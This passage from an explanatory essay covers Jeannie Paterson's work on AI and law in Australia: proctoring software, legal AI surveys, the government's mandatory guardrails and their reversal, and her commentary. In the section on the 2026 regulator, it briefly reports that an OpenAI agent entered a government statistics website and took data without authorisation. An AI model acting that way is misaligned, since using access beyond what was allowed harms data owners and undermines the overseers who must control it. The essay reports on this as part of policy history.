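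Companies reply that a person always makes the final decision. Coghlan and colleagues thought this was only a partial answer, because people tend to trust automated systems too much. An instructor can easily check a flag for someone else sitting down at the desk, but a flag for a change in lighting or a faint voice is much harder to interpret. Timing also matters, because an invigilator who sees two students talking can warn them on the spot, whereas someone watching a recording the next day can only accuse them or let it go.

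One company representative claimed that its software flagged suspicious cases with more than 95% accuracy. According to the essay, though, vendors' websites rarely or never cited rigorous studies. Even if the 95% figure were true, most of the students flagged could be innocent. If 20 of 1,000 candidates cheat, and the software classifies 95% of cheats and 95% of honest students correctly, it would flag 19 cheats and 49 honest students.

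Defenders of the software also argue that exam halls are already intrusive, since strangers watch students closely and inspect their belongings. Coghlan and colleagues answered that a fair comparison would be with an invigilator who sat beside the student and stared at their face for the whole exam. A remote supervisor can see into a bedroom, and may be able to pause and replay the video alone, without the protection that other people's presence gives a student in a hall. Coghlan and colleagues added that what counts as a loss of privacy depends partly on how the person feels about it, so students' discomfort itself makes the software harder to justify.

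The discussion of autonomy draws on Paterson's work on consent. Real consent would require good information and a genuine option to refuse, such as being able to choose a human invigilator instead. According to the essay, a university might find it unmanageable to offer that choice, so students need other safeguards. Their position is much like that of a customer with a standard form contract.

Coghlan and colleagues concluded that the software was neither a "silver bullet" nor completely evil, and that some of its functions might be acceptable. They were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the risks and left each university to weigh them. That is reasonable given the thin evidence, but they do not rank the values in their essay, so two universities could follow it carefully and reach opposite decisions. They are firmer about procedure, arguing that a university that adopts the software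 should tell students how it identifies cheating and give them a way to contest an accusation.

### Lawyers, courts and work abroad

In 2021 the Menzies Foundation, a charity, began funding the centre's Ninian Stephen Law Program, named after a former High Court judge and governor-general. The program helps lawyers respond to new technology through research, policy meetings and an annual public lecture. Cathy Foley, Finkel's successor as Chief Scientist, launched it with a speech in which she called for transparency about algorithms and the data behind them, according to her office's *Building public trust in a landscape of artificial intelligence and digital technologies*. Later speakers included Joseph Longo, chair of the national financial services regulator, in 2024, and Chief Justice Niall of the Supreme Court of Victoria in 2025.

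The program also produces a regular survey of how the legal profession uses generative AI. CAIDE's *Technology in the Law* (2025) collected publicly announced uses and policies for 2024. CAIDE published the third edition, *2026 May Snapshot* (2026), with the Law Institute of Victoria. The snapshot covers commercial products, law firms' announcements, tools that courts and governments have built, services for people who cannot afford a lawyer, and guidance from courts and regulators. Paterson worked on it with five CAIDE researchers.

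One entry describes how the law firm Ashurst tested Harvey, an AI system for lawyers, with more than 525 users in 23 offices. Ashurst reported saving about 80% of the time needed to draft certain British company filings and 45% on first drafts of legal briefings. Another entry covers Allens, an Australian firm that gave all its lawyers an AI research tool after trials with more than 60 people. The survey is a useful record of who adopted which tools and when. It is a poorer guide to how well the tools work because it relies on public announcements, and firms have more reason to publicise time savings than mistakes.

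The centre has worked abroad on two projects funded by Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade. In Vietnam, it trained lawyers to give ethical, rights-based advice on emerging technologies. In India, through Project BUILD, it is looking for barriers to the inclusive design of AI tools in digital healthcare and developing ethical policies for their use.

### Sole directorship and the second five years

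Paterson now directs the centre alone. CAIDE's *People* page lists her as director, with Coghlan and Cheong as deputies, though some other university pages still call her co-director. Miller, who describes himself as the founding co-director, is now a professor at the University of Queensland. *Tim Miller*, an entry in a database of computer science authors, lists his Melbourne affiliation as 2008 to 2023, so Paterson probably became sole director around 2023.

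The centre had grown by then. CAIDE's *2024 Annual Report* counts 26 peer-reviewed publications and 712 students taught, although the student figure is not directly comparable with the 168 who took a single subject in 2020. The centre's membership has also changed. Melbourne Law School's *From education to precision use, AI Centre eyes next five years* describes the centre as a collaboration between law and engineering, with arts, education and medicine as member faculties, and does not mention science.

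The same article announces renewed funding for a second five years, without giving the amount. In it, Paterson said the early work aimed to help the public, and lawyers in particular, understand AI. "The next phase moves from the general to the precise," she said. She meant responses to particular harms, such as scams and deepfakes, and uses of AI designed for particular settings, including courts, schools and mental health care (the subject of her recent book).

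The centre still provides general education. With AVPN, an Asian network of social investors, it runs workshops that prepare trainers to teach the basics of AI to charity staff in Australia and New Zealand.

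## Advice to government, citations by courts and public commentary

### The AI Expert Group

In early 2024 Paterson joined the AI Expert Group, a temporary panel of twelve that advised the Australian government on high-risk AI. After a public consultation, the government had concluded in January that voluntary commitments from companies would not be enough to prevent harm. The group first met on 2 February, and its term ran until 30 June. Ed Husic, the minister for industry and science, announced its members on 14 February, as Nickels (2024) reported in *ADM+S researchers appointed to new Federal Government artificial intelligence expert group*.

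The group was to help the Department of Industry, Science and Resources develop options for mandatory guardrails, according to the terms of reference quoted in the Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024). The guardrails were binding duties meant to make AI safe in high-risk settings, and the immediate work covered testing, transparency and accountability. The government also intended to set up a permanent expert body later.

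The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024) lists Paterson among the members. The others with a legal background included Kimberlee Weatherall, Nicolas Suzor, Ed Santow, the barrister Angus Lang and Terri Janke, an authority on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property. Simon Lucey and Toby Walsh were AI researchers, Peta Wyeth studied how people interact with computers, and Bill Simpson Young ran the Gradient Institute, which works on ethical AI. Bronwyn Fox was chief scientist of CSIRO, the national science agency, and Aurélie Jacquet chaired the national committee on AI standards.

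Four of the twelve members had ties to the same research network, the Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S). Weatherall and Suzor were chief investigators, Paterson was an affiliate, and the Gradient Institute was a partner. None of the twelve came from a large AI developer, though the department consulted industry separately.

### What the guardrails would have required

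In September 2024 the department published its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024). The paper proposed duties for developers, who build or adapt AI systems, and for deployers, who use them to provide a product or service. Both would have had to act before anyone was harmed, which would have partly answered the objection that contract and consumer law mostly operate after harm has occurred.

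Whether a system counted as high-risk would depend mainly on its use, including how likely and how severe its effects on people's rights, safety and legal position might be. Software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would qualify, but software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not. The government also proposed to cover all general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee all their uses.

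Under the ten guardrails, the CV scanner's developer and the employer using it would each need a published accountability process and a system for identifying and reducing risks. They would have to protect the software from attack, check the quality and origin of its data, test it before release and monitor it in use. A person would have to be able to understand its results and step in. The employer would tell applicants that software had helped decide their applications, and give rejected applicants a way to challenge the result. The developer would tell the employer what it needed to know about the software's risks. Both would keep records that outsiders could check, and would undergo a conformity assessment to certify their compliance.

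The duties to inform people and keep records would have been especially useful because the business holds nearly all the evidence, a problem that recurs in Paterson's work on AI. A rejected applicant who does not know that software was involved has little reason to complain about it. But the government had not settled how it would enforce the guardrails or who would be liable for a breach, so the applicant might have learned more without gaining any right to compensation.

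The government was considering three ways to legislate. It could amend existing laws one field at a time, pass a framework law with common definitions and amend other laws to match, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy. Consultation closed on 4 October 2024, according to ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024).

For the proposals, the department drew on the group's advice, earlier consultations, discussions with industry and civil society, and other parts of government. It did not attribute particular guardrails to the group or its members, so the proposals are not a record of what Paterson recommended.

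### From guardrails to existing law, and partly back

The law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the Productivity Commission recommended against mandatory guardrails and favoured existing laws that apply to any technology, to avoid discouraging innovation. The government took a similar view in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025, which leaves existing regulators responsible for AI in their own fields and has a new AI Safety Institute test advanced systems and advise the regulators. The plan's chapter *Keep Australians safe* cites a Treasury review that found consumers have the same strong protections for AI products as for traditional ones, and identified only minor rules to clarify. That finding fits Paterson's view that consumer law already covers much of what AI businesses do, though she has also pointed out gaps, such as the lack of a remedy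 for users whose AI companions lose their personalities.

Two of her former colleagues on the panel objected. Weatherall and two co-authors called the decision "a major reversal" in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025). Walsh asked why Australia did not need new AI regulation if Europe did. "We don't let the drug industry regulate itself," he added, in comments collected in the Science Media Centre's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'* (2025).

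Other experts quoted there defended the plan. Javaan Chahl, an engineer, thought it almost impossible to define AI precisely enough for a court without also covering ordinary software. The 2024 proposals reduced this difficulty by tying most of the duties to harmful uses, but they would still have needed a definition. Rob Nicholls, a researcher at the University of Sydney, welcomed the idea of amending existing laws but saw very little political will to do it. Parliament did pass one of his examples, the ban on unfair trading, seven months later.

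The government also dropped its plan for a permanent advisory body of AI experts, according to *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026).

Paterson does not appear to have commented publicly on the reversal, and her published work does not clearly support or oppose it. Like the government, she would rely on several existing bodies of law and their regulators. But her proposal for mental health chatbots also requires those regulators to coordinate, and some of them to check products before sale. The government's plan gives the AI Safety Institute a coordinating role but no power of its own to make companies test anything.

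The government changed direction again in 2026. In July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised Australian Standards for AI, which he expected Parliament to legislate early in 2027. His *AI in Australia's interests* is mostly about data centres, which would have to pay for their own new power supply and use water efficiently, and about artists' control over their work. The Australian Government's separate *AI Consumer safety priorities*, which followed, include a digital duty of care that would require AI companies to design for safety, and options for dealing with surveillance pricing, where a shop uses personal data to set each customer's price. Fraser, a legal scholar at the Queensland University of Technology, replied that most of these were old initiatives that the government had neglected for months or years. He also complained that it had abandoned the guardrails with almost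 no explanation after two and a half years of consultation and expert advice.

A security breach then led the government to make a firmer commitment. On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics and took information without authorisation. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. On 10 November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator that would enforce standards for every company wanting to offer frontier AI (the most advanced models) in Australia. Companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks and quickly report incidents, including any in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) adds that the rules will require independent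 checks of frontier models.

It was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, which is a problem for a plan that relies on existing law. Even so, the November standards would restore only part of the 2024 proposals. They apply to the companies behind the most advanced models. An employer that screens job applicants with a simpler system would still be subject only to the general law.

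### Commissioned reports and committee roles

Governments and regulators sought Paterson's advice on consumer and financial law well before 2024. Her Melbourne Law School page lists reviews of legal topics for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 2015; the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial services; the Australian Financial Complaints Authority in 2019; and the royal commission into banking. The page does not say what the reviews covered.

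The page dates her work for the royal commission to 2017, probably a year too early, since the government set up the commission only in mid-December. The work was probably a background paper that she and Nicola Howell wrote in 2018 on the law covering home loans, credit cards and car loans. Such papers explain the existing rules to a commission, which then decides who broke them and whether they need to change.

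Singapore Management University's *Jeannie Marie Paterson* also lists the Productivity Commission, the Australian Law Reform Commission, the Treasury and the Attorney-General's Department among the bodies Paterson has consulted for on law reform.

Paterson currently sits on the AI committee of Beyond Blue, a mental health charity, and on the consumer committee of the Victorian Legal Services Board and Commissioner, which regulates the state's lawyers. She advises the Consumer Policy Research Centre, which hosted the panel on unfair trading, and is an academic editor of the journal *Law, Technology and Humans*. She is also a fellow of the Australian Academy of Law, an honour from the legal profession.

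### Citations by courts and law reformers

According to Paterson's Melbourne Law School page, the High Court of Australia cited her work in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and the Supreme Court of Canada cited it in 2021. The page does not name the cases, but the Canadian one may be *Wastech Services v Greater Vancouver Sewerage and Drainage District*, decided that year. It concerned the limits on a party's discretion under a contract, the subject of her 2009 article. A regional authority could choose which sites a waste company hauled rubbish to, and its choice left the company short of its target profit. The court held that the authority had to use its discretion in good faith, for the purposes for which the contract had granted it, and that it had done so.

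Similarly, the High Court's 2023 citation could be in *Karpik v Carnival*, in which the court held that a cruise line's clause barring passengers from joining class actions was an unfair contract term. Both matches are guesses based on subject and date. A citation is also weak evidence of influence unless one knows why the judge cited the work, because judges cite scholars to summarise the law, trace its history or record a view they are about to reject, as well as to adopt an argument.

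The page also lists citations of her work in Australian government reports between 2019 and 2023, by the ACCC in 2019 and by the Australian Law Reform Commission in 2022 and 2023. The ACCC citation may come from its digital platforms inquiry, whose final report came out in 2019. She and Clifford later discussed that inquiry in their article on consent.

### Writing for the public

Paterson writes regularly for *Pursuit*, the University of Melbourne's online magazine, often with colleagues. Her page there lists articles on subjects ranging from TikTok's collection of users' faces and voices to financial firms that charged fees to dead clients.

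One of them deals with Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government used in the late 2010s to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. For example, someone might have earned $26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and correctly reported no income during six months on benefits. Averaging gave them an income of $1,000 every fortnight, so they appeared to have hidden $13,000 and had to prove otherwise. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

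Paterson and her co-authors argued that such algorithms encode the biases of the people and policies behind them. Robodebt supports this, because the arithmetic was simple and the software did what its designers wanted. A better explanation of the calculation would have exposed the false assumption but not corrected it. In another article, Paterson argued that important automated decisions should involve people who understand the context. A welfare officer who looked at the example above would probably have asked when the person was working. Consumer law could do little about Robodebt because the government was collecting debts, not selling anything. The government's AI safety priorities now include a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.

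Paterson's article on sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people, used the singer Taylor Swift as its example and argued that even famous victims struggle to get legal redress. Several ordinary remedies do not suit these cases well. Copyright usually belongs to whoever took the original photograph, and a defamation claim is harder if viewers know the image is false. The ban on misleading conduct applies to business, but many of the people who make these images are anonymous individuals who are not selling anything. Disclosure, Paterson's main answer to other kinds of misleading AI, does not help much either, because a video labelled as fake still humiliates the person in it.

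Australia has since made it a crime to share sexually explicit deepfakes without consent, and the government is working on a ban on the "nudify" apps that make them. A criminal offence may deter people and punish offenders the police can identify, but it does not by itself compensate the victim or remove every copy.

Another article concerned LaMDA, a Google language model that one of the company's engineers, Blake Lemoine, declared sentient in 2022. Google rejected the claim. Paterson and her co-authors questioned whether sentience was the right debate to have, and argued that AI's general lack of transparency raised bigger questions. At the time, outsiders could read the conversations Lemoine released but could not examine the model. Someone who takes machine sentience seriously could reply that it would matter a great deal if it were real, however transparent the company was. But investigating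 the claim would also require access to the model, so both concerns are reasons to demand that access.
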